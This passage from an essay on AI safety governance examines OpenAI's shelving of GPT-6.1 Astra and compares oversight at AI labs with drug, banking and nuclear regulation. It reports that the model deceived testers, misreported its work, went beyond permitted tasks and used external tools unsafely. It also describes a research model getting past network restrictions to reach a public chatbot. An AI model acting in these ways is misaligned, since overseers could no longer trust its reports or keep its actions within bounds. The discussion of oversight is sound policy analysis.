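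The successor failed for different reasons. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests, did not always report accurately what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes used external tools when that was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the result to the Wall Street Journal, whose report the other outlets followed.

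| Step | What is public |
|---|---|
| Testing | OpenAI ran the tests; the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the company did not name |
| Judging the results | Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on authorisation and on reporting its work |
| Recommendation | Nothing on whether the Safety Advisory Group gave one |
| Final decision | OpenAI as a company; no executive named |
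| Review by the board committee | Nothing |
| Outside tests | Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra |

The detail about two evaluations comes from Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. None of these accounts describes how OpenAI scored the evaluations, so we can't tell how much of the judging people did and how much other models did. Staff could have checked for the fault in reporting in a conventional way, by comparing the model's account of its work with a log of its actions. Whether an action went beyond the model's permission is harder to score, because somebody first has to decide what a vague instruction allows.

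Jain described the decision as a trade-off. A model that gives up easily on difficult tasks is less useful, while one that persists may carry on without asking. OpenAI's staff chose how much persistence to accept, much as somebody at the brake factory chose the program's setting. A drug batch must meet a specification that the quality unit approved beforehand. OpenAI has not published the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed. It may have a detailed written standard, but outsiders cannot check whether the next model meets the same standard or a lower one.

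The decision does show that people concerned with safety at OpenAI can stop a product at some commercial cost, since the company shelved the model a day before its annual developer conference. But OpenAI had added two models to the GPT-6 family the week before and had others coming, so it could give up one model more easily than a company with only one product. JPMorgan's reviewers faced a trading unit that wanted its new model at once, and the public record does not show how OpenAI's reviewers would fare under similar pressure.

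Jain also told CNBC that development must be safe inside the company too, but that the bar is extremely high "when we ship it to users", according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. So a model that misses the release bar may still be good enough for OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation that a model must pass before internal use, and monitoring of everything it does. It is unclear from the accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra whether staff kept using it. If they did, a model that OpenAI found too unreliable in reporting its own work could be helping to write code or analyse tests for its successors.

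In a separate incident before the shelving, on 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said this model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Automated monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The delay after the alert suggests that someone with the authority to stop a run needs to be on duty.

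### What the law adds

The law did not require OpenAI to have a group that could recommend against GPT-6.1 Astra. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but mostly lets them decide how to organise themselves internally. In the European Union, companies can meet their duties for the most capable models by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI's framework names one subsidiary as responsible under California's law and an Irish subsidiary as responsible in Europe, where that company's directors oversee the risks. A regulator would know which company to question, as with the licence holder of a nuclear plant, but no individual would have a role like that of Europe's Qualified Person.

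The missing legal protection matters most when a company reorganises. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). That source is a summary of press reports that the OECD labels as AI-written. The Safety Advisory Group is a separate body, and the other groups may do the work just as well. A drug company may also reorganise its quality unit, but it must always have one with the powers listed in the regulations. An AI developer can change the powers of its safety staff by revising its own document, though Anthropic's policy requires the board to approve changes after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes a record of them.

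The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, includes some of what is missing. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. On paper this resembles the system in banks, where validators challenge a model and auditors check the validators. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that ignored its auditor would face embarrassment at most. Earlier in September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

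An outside auditor who used the developer's own model to search the logs would share that model's blind spots, even with separate staff, management and finances. Ghanem makes this objection to the engineering standard for independent verification, which defines independence in organisational terms. Auditors would therefore need to disclose which models they use and measure how often those models miss the same faults as the models they audit.

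The rules are also weakest on models that never leave the company. OpenAI's legal framework covers internal use in only "some cases". Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, criticised Anthropic because its separate framework for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal use, according to thezvi. Calvin also objected to a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would override significant parts of state law and, in his view, make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by pointing to the company's support for California's law and its delay of an earlier model.

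A rule that applies when a drug is released is enough to protect patients, because an unreleased batch can't harm them. But an AI model can affect later safety decisions before its release, because staff may ask it to write tests for the next model or grade that model's answers. Anthropic's voluntary policy covers part of this by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed. By then staff may have used the model for weeks, and the company's own employees make that finding.
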